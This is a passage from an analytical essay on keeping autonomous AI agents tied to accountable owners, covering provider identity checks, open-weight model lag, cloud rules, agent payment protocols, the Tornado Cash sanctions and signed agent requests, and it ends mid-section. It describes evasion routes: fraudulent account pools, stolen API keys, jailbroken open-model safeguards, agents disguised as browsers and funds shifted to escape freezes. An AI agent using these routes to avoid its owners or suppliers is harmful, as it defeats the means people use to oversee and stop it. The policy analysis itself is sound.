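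Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* asks for similar documents and says the checks apply to "a few use cases" so far. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company may demand identification from accounts that show signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans those that fail to provide it.

Neither company's instructions mention a later check that the customer is still alive, still employed or still aware of the agent. An owner who passed verification in 2025 and died in 2026 would still look like a customer in good standing as long as the bills were paid, even automatically.

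Anthropic already has most of what it would need to check regularly that an account still has an owner, since it can require a person to show an ID and a live face to keep the account. It currently does this when it finds an account suspicious. Requiring it every year as well would tether agents to their owners, and would work fairly well for owners who have died or left. Many customers would dislike showing their face to a software supplier every year, though, and a provider that introduced this requirement alone would probably lose some of them to competitors.

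### The customer who pays and the person responsible

Verification identifies the account holder, who may know very little about the agent. At a large company, the head of IT may hold one account for hundreds of agents that other people built. A start-up that sells ready-made agents may use one account to serve thousands of customers, each of whom gives an agent a goal and starts it. The model provider has verified the start-up but does not know who set up a particular agent or why.

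Anthropic's misuse report describes an extreme case. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, using 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The customers believed that Kimi was answering them. If one of them had been running a harmful agent, Anthropic could have traced it only as far as Moonshot, even with perfect checks on its account holders.

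A provider could require any business that passes on access to use a separate key for each agent its customers run and to keep a current contact for every key. The provider could then suspend one abandoned agent without cutting off the business's other customers. This is a reasonable remedy for honest intermediaries. It relies on the business to collect accurate contacts, but the business would risk its contract and reputation if it didn't.

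### Neglected agents and determined operators

Cutting off access to a model works best against neglected agents that run on paid models. The provider can do it without finding the owner, reaching the machine or getting help from an employer, and nobody is trying to open a replacement account. The main exception is an agent that, like MJ Rathbun, has several providers to fall back on.

Providers have much less power over an operator who refuses to be accountable. They can stop that operator's agent only while it needs their models, and only if they recognise whose agent it is.

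Evading the checks is common enough that businesses specialise in it. Proxy services open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, then sell access through these accounts and stolen keys to people the provider would turn away. In the largest campaign Anthropic reports, Alibaba used two main pools of fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities into its own models. One pool had nearly 5,000 accounts, with disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections routed through home internet addresses. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the other.

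Criminals also steal keys from legitimate customers. Hackers linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen key for roughly three weeks to attack further organisations. Verifying the customer's identity didn't prevent this, because someone else was using the key. A key that expired every week might have cut the hackers off sooner, provided they couldn't also steal its replacement.

Spreading a harmful operation over several providers makes it harder for any of them to recognise it. One group ran more than 20 variants of a fake dating app. Claude wrote the conversations, about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Another company's model suggested replies for paid workers to send, and a third model made the profile pictures. Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud.

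Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre attributes attackers' falling costs largely to freely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The agency doesn't estimate how many attackers use resellers rather than open models.

Anthropic's figures include only the accounts it caught, and Anthropic competes with several of the companies it accuses. Most of the large operations also had far more money and staff than a hobbyist who wants to release an agent. A hobbyist can buy from the same resellers, but resold access seems unreliable for an agent meant to run for years without its operator, because the provider may ban the underlying accounts at any time and somebody then has to find another seller. An agent with its own wallet might eventually be able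 to find one itself.

People evading checks also move to whichever provider checks least. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because of its safeguards. Its staff switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model, which they judged less well protected. If only one provider required agents to have a responsible owner, operators who objected would probably switch to another provider.

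### How far behind the open models are

An operator can also avoid closed providers by using an open-weight model. How much this disadvantages the operator depends on how much worse open models are than closed ones, a gap researchers usually express as a time delay.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by taking the best open-weight model's score on a general index of ability and finding the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

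Estimates of the delay are longer for hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail closed models by six to seven months (Lee and Barry, 2026, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a delay of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The Epoch AI paper also gives a figure for general ability, and *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests of various abilities.

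| Source | What it compared | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public tests | 4 to 6 months |
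| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The difference between public and private tests suggests that the shorter estimates may make open models look better than they are, since developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Even so, all the estimates are under a year.

### Why a short delay weakens the chokepoint

When a provider refuses an operator, the operator loses whatever advantage that provider's model has over the best one they can get elsewhere. Open models are three to seven months behind, so the operator can wait for one to catch up. If they were ten years behind, a refusal would end most ambitious projects.

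Suppose a new kind of fraud first becomes possible with a closed model released in March. Until some time between June and October, closed providers can withhold that capability from anyone who won't name a responsible owner. After that, an open model also has the capability, and the providers' refusal no longer prevents the fraud. This change is permanent because, as AISI points out, a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer ban users or withdraw the model.

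Many harmful projects don't need a recent model. The attack on Scott Shambaugh took some web searches and 1,100 words of fluent prose, which plenty of open-weight models can manage. The delay protects mainly against harms that depend on the newest abilities, and hacking is probably the clearest example. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected users because it could build sophisticated attacks by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September, Z.ai had released an open-weight model that was also strong at this. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but AISI likewise found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of the model's previous version.

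Leaving a closed provider may also save money. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a simulated attack on a company network that used 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

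Low prices also make neglected agents harder to tether. A customer who finds quarterly renewals annoying can move to a cheaper service that doesn't require them, even if they aren't trying to escape responsibility. If that customer later forgets about the agent, the original provider can no longer stop it. Providers therefore need a check that ordinary customers will tolerate, which is another reason to prefer one sign-in every few months to frequent interruptions.

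### Renting the computer instead

Anyone can download the best open models, but few people can run them at home. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters. Even compressed to four bits each, the parameters take up 1.5 terabytes, which would fill about 47 consumer graphics cards with 32 gigabytes of memory apiece. Most operators who want this model will have to run it on somebody else's hardware.

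An operator can run an open-weight model on someone else's computers in two ways. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that publishing a model's weights allows other organisations to host it, so an operator can pay one of these hosts for each request. The host can close accounts, expire keys and count requests, as a closed provider can. But if it requires each agent to have a responsible owner, a competitor can offer the same model without that requirement. Alternatively, the operator can rent a server and load the model onto it. The company renting out the server can switch it off, but it usually doesn't inspect what its customers run and may not know that the server is running an agent.

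Governments could stop hosts from competing through lax identity checks by requiring the same checks of all of them. In January 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers who open or maintain accounts. The companies would also have to report transactions with foreigners that could lead to the training of a large AI model useful for cyberattacks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still listed the rule as a proposal in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which relies on a copy from March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked one of the two executive orders behind it.

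A different American rule on rented computing took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a licence requirement for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), presents it as a way to stop companies from avoiding chip export limits by renting the chips in a third country. The rule does not affect someone in Ohio who rents a server for one agent.

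India has gone further in one respect. In 2022 its national cybersecurity agency ordered cloud and server companies to keep validated names, addresses and contact details for both foreign and domestic customers, and to record why they were renting.

Rules like these would make it easier to trace an operator after an agent had done harm, which might deter some people from releasing one, but they would do less to stop the agent. The 2024 proposal covered only foreigners, so an American could have released an agent on an American server without any check. To work as a tether, a customer-identification rule would also have to require the host to confirm regularly that a responsible person was still there, and to suspend the server if nobody answered.

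### Models that fit on a home computer

Smaller models don't need a host. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on consumer graphics cards matched the performance of the best closed models within a year.

Together with the delays in the table, this shows roughly how long each enforcer matters. For about three to seven months after a new ability appears, operators can get it only from a closed provider. For perhaps another five to nine months, they can get it from an open-weight model but need to rent a large machine to run it, so a cloud company could still refuse them. After about a year, they can run such a model at home. This last step may now take longer than it did in 2025 because the leading open models have grown so large. A home computer may also run a model too slowly for some tasks.

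AI models keep gaining new abilities, so model providers and cloud companies will always control something that some operators want. But an operator whose project needs only the abilities of last year's best model can probably buy a suitable machine and avoid relying on either kind of company.

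## Payment networks and the Tornado Cash precedent

An agent running on its operator's own computer may still buy data, a domain name or time on another machine, and someone has to accept the payment. On a card network, several companies can refuse each payment, and one of them usually knows the cardholder's legal name. A payment on a public blockchain needs little more than a valid signature, so most refusals have to come from the companies people use to reach the blockchain or to spend what they hold there.

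### Buying with a card

Suppose an owner tells an agent to buy a water filter for no more than $40 when one comes into stock, and then goes to bed. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the specification for AP2, a scheme Google introduced in 2025, sets out how the agent can make the purchase with nobody present.

The agent first drafts two "open mandates", which state what it may buy and how it may pay. Ordinary software, with no AI model involved, shows them to the owner, who signs them. The mandates name the agent's signing key, so another program can't use them. When the filter comes into stock, the shop sends the agent a signed record of the item and the price. The agent then prepares "closed mandates" for that exact purchase and signs them with its key.

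The agent then sends the payment mandates to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet company, which must confirm that the signatures are genuine and the purchase is within the owner's limits before it releases a payment credential. The card network makes the same check if it takes part. The shop compares the other mandate with the purchase it offered, and its payment processor confirms that the credential is for this purchase. Any of these four can refuse, and they must use ordinary code for the checks, even if they use an AI model to communicate with the agent.

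AP2 relies on the owner's signature or on a list of trusted agent companies, while Visa approves agents individually. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, an agent is vetted in a Visa programme and then receives its own signing key. The agent signs its requests to shops, and Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* tells shops how to check the signature. According to Visa, the signed message also indicates that the agent is there to look up or buy a specific product. The signature helps a shop tell an approved agent from a hostile bot, but it would still be valid if the agent's owner died.

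The filter payment would likewise still go through in the morning if the owner died in the night. But AP2 limits what happens afterwards, because an agent may use an open mandate for only one purchase, and each new mandate needs a new signature. The specification also recommends, but doesn't require, setting the expiry date only as far ahead as the task needs. A one-week mandate would therefore tether a neglected agent tightly, since the dead owner's agent could buy one filter during that week and then nothing more.

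AP2 has two weak points. The agent is responsible for following the rule against reusing a mandate, so a dishonest agent could break it unless the credential provider kept its own records. AP2 also lets a trusted agent company sign in place of the user. If the company signed automatically for a filter every month, the agent could keep buying filters until the card stopped working.

An operator who wants nobody to be accountable would probably avoid all this, because a card can normally be traced to a bank that has checked somebody's identity. The operator could give the agent a stolen card, or have it type a card number into an ordinary checkout page as if it were a person, but banks cancel stolen cards, so an agent meant to run for years would keep needing new ones. Digital currency is a more obvious choice.

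### Paying with stablecoins

A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one dollar. It suits agents because it moves over a blockchain like any other cryptocurrency but keeps a steady price.

x402, a payment method that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase published in May 2025, lets a program pay with stablecoins during an ordinary web request. It takes its name from a web status code, 402, which means "Payment Required" and which websites had hardly ever used. An agent asks a server for, say, a page of market data. The server replies with code 402, a price of one cent and an address to pay. The agent signs a payment for that amount and repeats its request with the signed payment attached. The server checks the payment, often through an intermediary called a facilitator that also submits it to the blockchain, and sends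 the data.

The agent needs no account with the seller and gives no name. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites x402 and AP2 as examples of ways machines could pay without a person, and notes that some services selling access to AI models, including OpenRouter, already accept cryptocurrency. The seller or the facilitator can refuse payments from a suspicious address, but an agent can create a new one in a fraction of a second at no cost.

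A stablecoin's issuer has more power. The largest dollar stablecoins, Circle's USDC and Tether's USDT, each run on a smart contract in which the issuer keeps a list of blocked addresses. Once the issuer adds an address, the contract rejects transfers out of it, so the holder still has the coins but can't spend them. This works even if the agent's key is sealed inside hardware that nobody can open, because the issuer doesn't need the key.

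The GENIUS Act, an American law on stablecoins that President Trump signed in July 2025, makes this power compulsory. It takes effect no later than January 18, 2027. Issuers must be technically able to freeze, seize or destroy coins, or prevent their transfer, when a lawful order requires it. Such an order must identify the coins or accounts with reasonable particularity and be open to appeal. Issuers must also have procedures for blocking transactions that break the law, and they come under the same anti-money-laundering statute as banks. American exchanges may sell a foreign issuer's coins only if that issuer is also able to obey such orders.

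None of this requires an issuer to find out whether an address belongs to a person, an agent or an agent whose owner has died. A freeze is therefore a form of revocation, so somebody first has to notice the agent and identify its address.

The operator of a released agent could also prepare for a freeze by telling the agent to convert its earnings immediately into ether, the Ethereum blockchain's own currency, which has no issuer that could freeze it. The agent would then lose money if ether's price fell. It would also have to convert some ether back into stablecoins whenever a seller accepted nothing else, and the issuer could freeze those stablecoins if it had identified the agent's new address in time.

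### A program that nobody could switch off

Tornado Cash provides the closest real test of whether outside companies can control software that has no off switch by refusing service. It is a mixer, a program that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Anyone can see every transfer on Ethereum, so a person who repays a friend also lets that friend see their other payments. Tornado Cash breaks the link between the address a user pays from and the one they withdraw to. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 1 ether, into a shared pool along with a code derived from a secret. Later the user proves that they know the secret behind one of the deposits, without revealing which one, and the program pays 1 ether to a new address. If 1,000 people have deposited 1 ether each, an observer has about a one in a thousand chance of guessing who made a given withdrawal.

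Tornado Cash launched in 2019, and in 2020 its developers gave up the ability to change its main contracts. After that, only a change to Ethereum itself could have stopped the contracts. Ethereum's users had made such a change once, in 2016, to deal with a contract called The DAO. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* points out that this required a contested split of the network.

On August 8, 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, barring Americans from dealing with it. The Treasury said people had used it to launder more than $7 billion. Its main websites went down, and some exchanges blocked transactions involving the sanctioned addresses. Popular wallet programs removed access or displayed warnings, and several companies that connect wallets to the blockchain refused to relay requests to Tornado Cash.

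The stablecoin issuer Circle quickly froze about $75,000 of USDC held at the listed addresses. Tether, another issuer, said it would wait for instructions from law enforcement. Neither could freeze the ether in the pools, which was most of the money.

### How far its use fell

All the measurements show a steep fall, but they differ in its size. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) covers roughly the first eight weeks. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, covers Ethereum until the end of 2023. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) adds two other blockchains and continues to June 2025. *Crypto privacy after sanctions* (Wu and Bear, 2026) compares Tornado Cash with rival mixers.

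| Source | What it measured | Fall after the sanctions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* | Daily deposits, to October 1, 2022 | About 83% |
| Brownworth and colleagues | Average weekly transactions on Ethereum, to December 2023 | 72% |
| Cristodaro and colleagues | Weekly transactions on three blockchains, within a month | More than 90% |
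| Wu and Bear | Daily transactions with the main version on Ethereum | 97% |

The 72% figure is probably the best guide to the lasting effect on Ethereum. It is based on a fall in average weekly deposits from about 1,184 to 307, and in withdrawals from 1,093 to 341. Cristodaro and colleagues use a much higher pre-sanctions average of more than 3,800 deposits a week, which conflicts with their own data. They count about 202,000 deposits on Ethereum in more than five years, but at 3,800 a week, deposits would have reached that total in about one year. Their higher figure may describe a busy period just before the sanctions.

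The sources also conflict over how much money stayed in the pools, which matters because a mixer with few deposits hides little. According to Cristodaro and colleagues, the Ethereum pools once held more than 200,000 ether, lost over two-thirds of it within 18 months and kept shrinking. But their counts of deposits and withdrawals imply that about 148,000 ether was still there in June 2025. Brownworth and colleagues found that after an initial rush to withdraw, deposits recovered and eventually exceeded their earlier level in every pool except the one for the largest amounts. Wu and Bear likewise report that more money entered than left after the sanctions. So it seems that far fewer people used Tornado Cash, but those who did still trusted it with a lot of money.

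Some of the people who deposited into Tornado Cash after the sanctions were new users. Between August 9 and October 1, 2022, 487 addresses deposited ether worth about $63 million, and only 75 of them had used Tornado Cash before the sanctions. Some of the other 412 may have belonged to earlier users, since one person can have several addresses.

### Why transactions still went through

A transaction takes effect only when someone includes it in a block, the batch of transactions that the network adds to the ledger. In 2022 one large Ethereum mining company, Ethermine, stopped processing Tornado Cash deposits and withdrawals, but other miners continued. After Ethereum ended mining that September, specialist firms called builders took over assembling most blocks. Brownworth and colleagues studied 12 large builders, which produced about 79% of blocks, and found that the share of blocks containing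 Tornado Cash transactions generally rose after the sanctions. Earlier research had found that Tornado Cash transactions were delayed by only seconds.

The builders and validators who accepted these transactions do not seem to have done it for money, since blocks containing them carried lower fees on average. Brownworth and colleagues attribute the choice to principle. Some builders may also have thought that the sanctions didn't apply to them. After a court ruled in the government's favour in August 2023, several large builders began to leave out Tornado Cash transactions. Two builders then accounted for more than half of the blocks that still included them. If those two had also refused, users might have faced much longer delays, but a transaction needs only one willing builder or validator to get through eventually.

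Cooperation with the sanctions was strongest among users and weakened with distance from them. Many users stopped using Tornado Cash, some builders refused to include its transactions in blocks, and the operators of the thousands of computers that store and check the ledger apparently made no effort to reject anything. The companies that dealt directly with the public had the most to lose from defying the Treasury, and they could easily close a website or block an address.

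Their caution also spread well beyond American companies. Use fell by nearly as much on the two blockchains with weaker links to the United States. Cristodaro and colleagues suggest this was partly because major wallets use the same compliance software on several blockchains.

### The contracts and the developers in court

Six users sued the Treasury over its sanctions on Tornado Cash. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that smart contracts nobody can change are not "property" the government can block under the sanctions law. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025, but by June activity on the service had hardly recovered.

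In May 2024, a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev, one of Tornado Cash's three founders, to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. According to Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars*, Pertsev argued that the program's design made it impossible for him to prevent abuse. The court answered that he and his co-founders had chosen that design, and that he should have built in a way to act against abuse if he had wanted one. It also held against him that he had told victims of theft he could do nothing for them.

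In August 2025 an American jury convicted another founder, Roman Storm, on a charge concerning an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on the more serious charge of money laundering.

The Dutch court's reasoning would fit the deliberate release of an agent quite well. Someone who removes every means of stopping an agent and then says they can't stop it would be making Pertsev's argument. But this was only one trial court's decision, and Pertsev has appealed. His lawyer, Judith de Boer, asks in DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?* (2026) whether a developer who can't change the code should be responsible forever for what other people do with it. The Fund is an advocacy group that opposes the conviction. Its moderator hoped for an appeal hearing in 2027.

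De Boer also notes that people kept using the contracts while Pertsev was in prison. His imprisonment may deter other founders, but it did not stop the program. Prosecutors could bring these cases because the founders were identifiable. If someone released an agent anonymously, prosecutors would first have to find that person.

### What an agent has to keep buying

A deployed contract costs its developers nothing to keep available, because the network's computers store it and each user pays a fee for the computation in their transaction. Tornado Cash would still be available after ten years without users. An agent needs a computer running somewhere, and if the computer is rented, the agent has to pay for it every week. Suppliers could therefore stop an agent completely by refusing to serve it, whereas refusals only made Tornado Cash less convenient and less private.

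But the agent needs only one willing supplier of each thing. Suppose 20 companies rent out servers for cryptocurrency, and each has a 90% chance of refusing agents that can't show a responsible owner. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 refuse is 0.9^20, or about 12%. Even if each has a 99% chance of refusing, the agent will still find a willing company about 18% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real companies would not decide independently. If most of them bought the same screening software, as wallet companies did, they would tend to refuse the same customers. A willing company could also charge more than the agent can earn.

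An agent is also harder to block by address. The Tornado Cash contracts stay at fixed addresses, so a company could block them all with one short list, but an agent can move its money to a new address at any time. Investigators could follow the transfers on the public ledger unless the agent sent the money through a mixer such as Tornado Cash, which still works.

If suppliers regularly asked for proof of a responsible owner, they would probably stop a neglected agent that pays its own bills, unless it had instructions to find suppliers that don't ask. An operator who released an agent on purpose would give it those instructions.

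### Lawful users who lost access

The strongest evidence against broad payment controls is who stopped using Tornado Cash. Wu and Bear cite a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, which estimated that about 70% of Tornado Cash's volume before the sanctions had no link to crime. The Dutch court's figures are roughly consistent with this estimate. It counted $2.2 billion in criminal proceeds, less than a third of the Treasury's figure of $7 billion.

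The share of depositors who had received their money from centralised exchanges, which generally check customers' identities, fell from about 14% before the sanctions to under 3% afterwards. Average daily use of all Ethereum mixers, including those the government had not sanctioned, fell by 48%. Yet attackers used Tornado Cash in 78% of Ethereum-related security incidents through to mid-2025, according to another study that Wu and Bear cite. Wu and Bear think the most sophisticated criminals had mostly moved to other methods by then.

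Some of the people who lost access had serious reasons for wanting privacy. Bota Jardemalie, a human rights lawyer with political asylum from Kazakhstan, spoke at the DeFi Education Fund event about activists who depend on privacy tools, and warned that authoritarian governments use Western financial rules against them.

Agents with responsible owners could lose access in much the same way. A cautious server company would refuse any agent it had doubts about, because serving the wrong one might lead to prosecution, while turning away a legitimate one would lose only a small sale. Owners without standard identity documents would have the most trouble satisfying such a company. A mistaken freeze would also affect the agent's customers, who might have paid for work that the agent could no longer afford to finish.

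Some newer mixers try to separate lawful users from criminals. Railgun checks each deposit against lists of stolen or sanctioned funds, and users can later prove that their money passed the check without revealing anything else about it. Its share of mixer transactions on Ethereum rose from 13% in 2022 to about 70% in 2025. An agent could similarly prove to a seller that a responsible person had renewed its permission within the past 90 days, without revealing who that person was. Railgun's users have to trust the companies that compile its lists. An agent's owner would have to trust the organisation that confirmed the renewals, which could cut off a lawful agent by mistake or under political pressure.

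## Websites that admit only identified agents

Before a website can ask for proof of a responsible owner, it has to detect that its visitor is an agent, and preferably identify which one. Sites have traditionally relied on the user-agent string and the internet address. The user-agent string is a line of text in which the visiting program gives its name, for instance as a version of the Chrome browser, but any program can send any name. The internet address identifies the network a request comes from, but often not the company using it, because cloud companies rent the same addresses to one customer after another.

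*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a replacement known as Web Bot Auth, in which agents sign their requests. Thibault Meunier works at Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for many websites, and Sandor Major works at Google. The September 2026 version is a working draft, not yet a standard, of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards.

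### How an agent signs a request

Suppose a travel company runs an agent that compares hotel prices. The company generates a private key, which only the agent's software uses, and a matching public key, which it publishes in a file at a set address on its website.

When the agent requests a page from a hotel's site, its software uses the private key to compute a signature. The signature covers at least the name of the hotel's site, the web address of the public key, and the times the signature was created and will expire. Meunier and Major recommend that the signature expire within 24 hours of its creation. The agent attaches the signature and the key's address to the request.

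The hotel's site then downloads the public key, keeps a copy for later requests, and checks the signature against it. The check can succeed, fail or be inconclusive, for example because the travel company's website is down. The hotel then decides what to do with the request. Its network provider can also check signatures on its behalf. Akamai, one of the largest such providers, does this on its own servers and lets each customer choose whether to admit, delay, challenge or block verified agents.

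Anyone who intercepts a signed request may be able to reuse its signature. If the signature covers only the site's name, it works for every page on that site until it expires. An agent can prevent most such reuse by also signing the address of the exact page and making the signature expire quickly.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that whoever signed the request holds a key published at a particular address. Meunier and Major state that it does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator can also abandon one address and set up another. The draft contains nothing to prevent this, because it is meant for honest operators who want sites to recognise their agents.

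MJ Rathbun could have met this standard. The agent had its own website, so its operator could in principle have published a key there and had the agent sign everything it sent. GitHub would then have known that the same agent was behind each request, but Scott Shambaugh would still not have known whom to contact.

Many commercial agents use a key that belongs to a platform rather than to the person in charge. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* defines "signed agents" as agents that end users direct but whose requests the hosting or browser platform signs. A site can therefore tell which platform an agent came from but not which customer started it. If one customer's agent misbehaves, the site can complain to the platform or block all its users.

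The signature doesn't prove that an AI model is involved either. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes that an ordinary scripted program can use an agent's authenticated identity, and therefore argues for a separate way to verify that a model is taking part.

A signature is also not evidence that anyone is looking after the agent, because software does the signing. Published keys can expire, and the key in the draft's example lasts 30 days, but a program can publish a replacement, just as programs now renew websites' certificates.

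Under the draft, a site also must not discard its stored copy of an operator's key just because it can't reach the address where the key is published, since a brief outage would otherwise cut off all of the operator's agents at once. This is sensible engineering, but it is the opposite of a heartbeat, which treats an operator's silence as a warning. The draft has no system for revocation, so an operator who loses control of a key can only remove it from the published file. Each site will keep accepting the key until it next updates its copy, and the draft's example file lets sites keep a copy for a day.

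Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026), who write on internet policy and AI ethics, argue in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* that an action that passes through a chain of agents, platforms and tools may remain technically traceable while nobody is accountable for it in practice. They want sites to be able to check whom an agent is acting for, what that person authorised and for how long.

A platform could supply some of this through Web Bot Auth, which lets an agent include extra information in what it signs. The platform could add the date on which a person last confirmed they still wanted the agent, and a site could refuse any agent whose date was more than 90 days old. This would work as a tether for neglected agents. But the date would be only as reliable as the platform that supplied it, and an operator who ran their own agent could enter a new date every day.

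A site that admits only identified agents has to decide whose signatures to trust. If it admits every agent with a valid signature, it will admit a released agent whose operator has registered a domain name and published a key. If it admits only agents from a short list of approved platforms, it will keep that agent out, but it will also exclude agents run by hobbyists who use their own software and watch it carefully. The signed payments that card networks are introducing involve a similar choice.

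### Which agents sign

At the end of 2025, only one of the 30 agent products that Staufer and colleagues documented, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. For 21 of the 30, they found no documentation that the product disclosed by default that it was an AI.

Google has since begun to sign some traffic. According to its *Changelog*, on March 20, 2026, it introduced a user-agent name for agents acting on users' requests, and on May 4 it published instructions for checking their signatures. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* explains that only some of the company's agents use the system and that those don't sign every request. A site that refused every unsigned agent today would therefore turn away some of Google's. Google advises sites to keep checking internet addresses and user-agent strings as well.

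Sites can adopt signature checks faster than agents adopt signing, because a few network providers can run the checks for millions of sites. Cloudflare and Akamai both support Web Bot Auth, and Cloudflare alone serves more than a fifth of all websites. Those sites could check signatures with little effort. It is unclear how many sites refuse unsigned agents, but the number is probably small. Meunier and Major warn against treating a missing signature as suspicious, because most requests have none, including nearly all requests from people.

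Sites also have a commercial reason to admit unsigned agents. A hotel that turns one away may lose the booking to a competitor. The hotel gains little by refusing, since a booking from an agent whose owner has died pays as well as any other, although the hotel may lose that income if the guest doesn't arrive.

### Agents that pass as browsers

An operator who doesn't want sites to identify an agent can leave its requests unsigned and make the agent look like a person's browser. Staufer and colleagues found six commercial products that do something similar, using Chrome-like user-agent strings and connecting from home or local internet addresses. One product, Browser Use, advertises that its agents get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

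Refusing unsigned agents therefore works only if the site can tell them from people, who don't sign their requests either. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, tested how well the usual defences do this. Between January and May 2026 they set up test websites with different defences, alone and in combination, and sent six AI web agents to them. Each site had a clock and a short form. An agent succeeded if it got past the defences and submitted the form with a code that changed on each visit, which showed that it had loaded the live page.

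| Defence | How it works | How an agent can get past it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| robots.txt | A file on the site lists the pages that bots should avoid | Ignores the file |
| User-agent filter | The site blocks programs that give certain names | Gives a browser's name |
| CAPTCHA | The visitor solves a puzzle, or software judges whether the visitor behaves like a person | Solves the puzzle, or pays a service whose workers solve it |
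| Proof of work | The visitor's computer has to complete a calculation | Completes the calculation |

Some of the agents got past every defence in the test, but Fayolle and colleagues could still distinguish all six from people, and from one another, by fingerprinting, which compares many small technical details of a visit with those of known programs. A browser reveals its fonts, its plugins, the screen size, and which encryption methods it supports and in what order. An agent may claim to be Chrome on a laptop but have a set of fonts normally found only on a server. Tools meant to hide such signs often made the agents easier to detect, perhaps because the tools introduce inconsistencies of their own.

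This is encouraging for sites, but the six agents were existing products whose features the researchers could study. An operator who builds an agent for long-term release could test it against the same fingerprinting methods and keep changing it until it passed. Even a perfect fingerprint would identify only the software, so a site may be unable to tell apart two people who use the same product, including when one of them has died.

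The study also doesn't establish how many real visitors a site would block by mistake. Fayolle and colleagues used their own machines for their examples of human visits, and these can't represent everyone who browses with an old phone, a screen reader or privacy software that hides the details fingerprinting relies on. Reliable public figures for wrongly blocked visitors are hard to find, and companies that sell bot detection have little reason to publish them.

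Even a detector with a small error rate could block more people than agents if agents make up a small share of visits. Suppose a site gets 100,000 visits a day from people and 1,000 from unsigned agents, and its detector catches 95% of the agents but also flags 1% of the people. It would block 950 agents and 1,000 people. If agents also made 100,000 visits, the same detector would block 95,000 agents and 1,000 people, which most site owners would find much easier to accept.

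The second case may be realistic. According to Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on*, more than half of internet traffic in 2026 is non-human. But that figure includes crawlers that collect pages for search engines and AI training, many of which identify themselves, so agents that pass as people must make up a smaller share. A site could also ask flagged visitors to sign in instead of blocking them, which would make its mistakes less harmful.

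### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

A site that can't reliably detect an unsigned agent can ask a court to keep it out. Amazon has done this with Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user.

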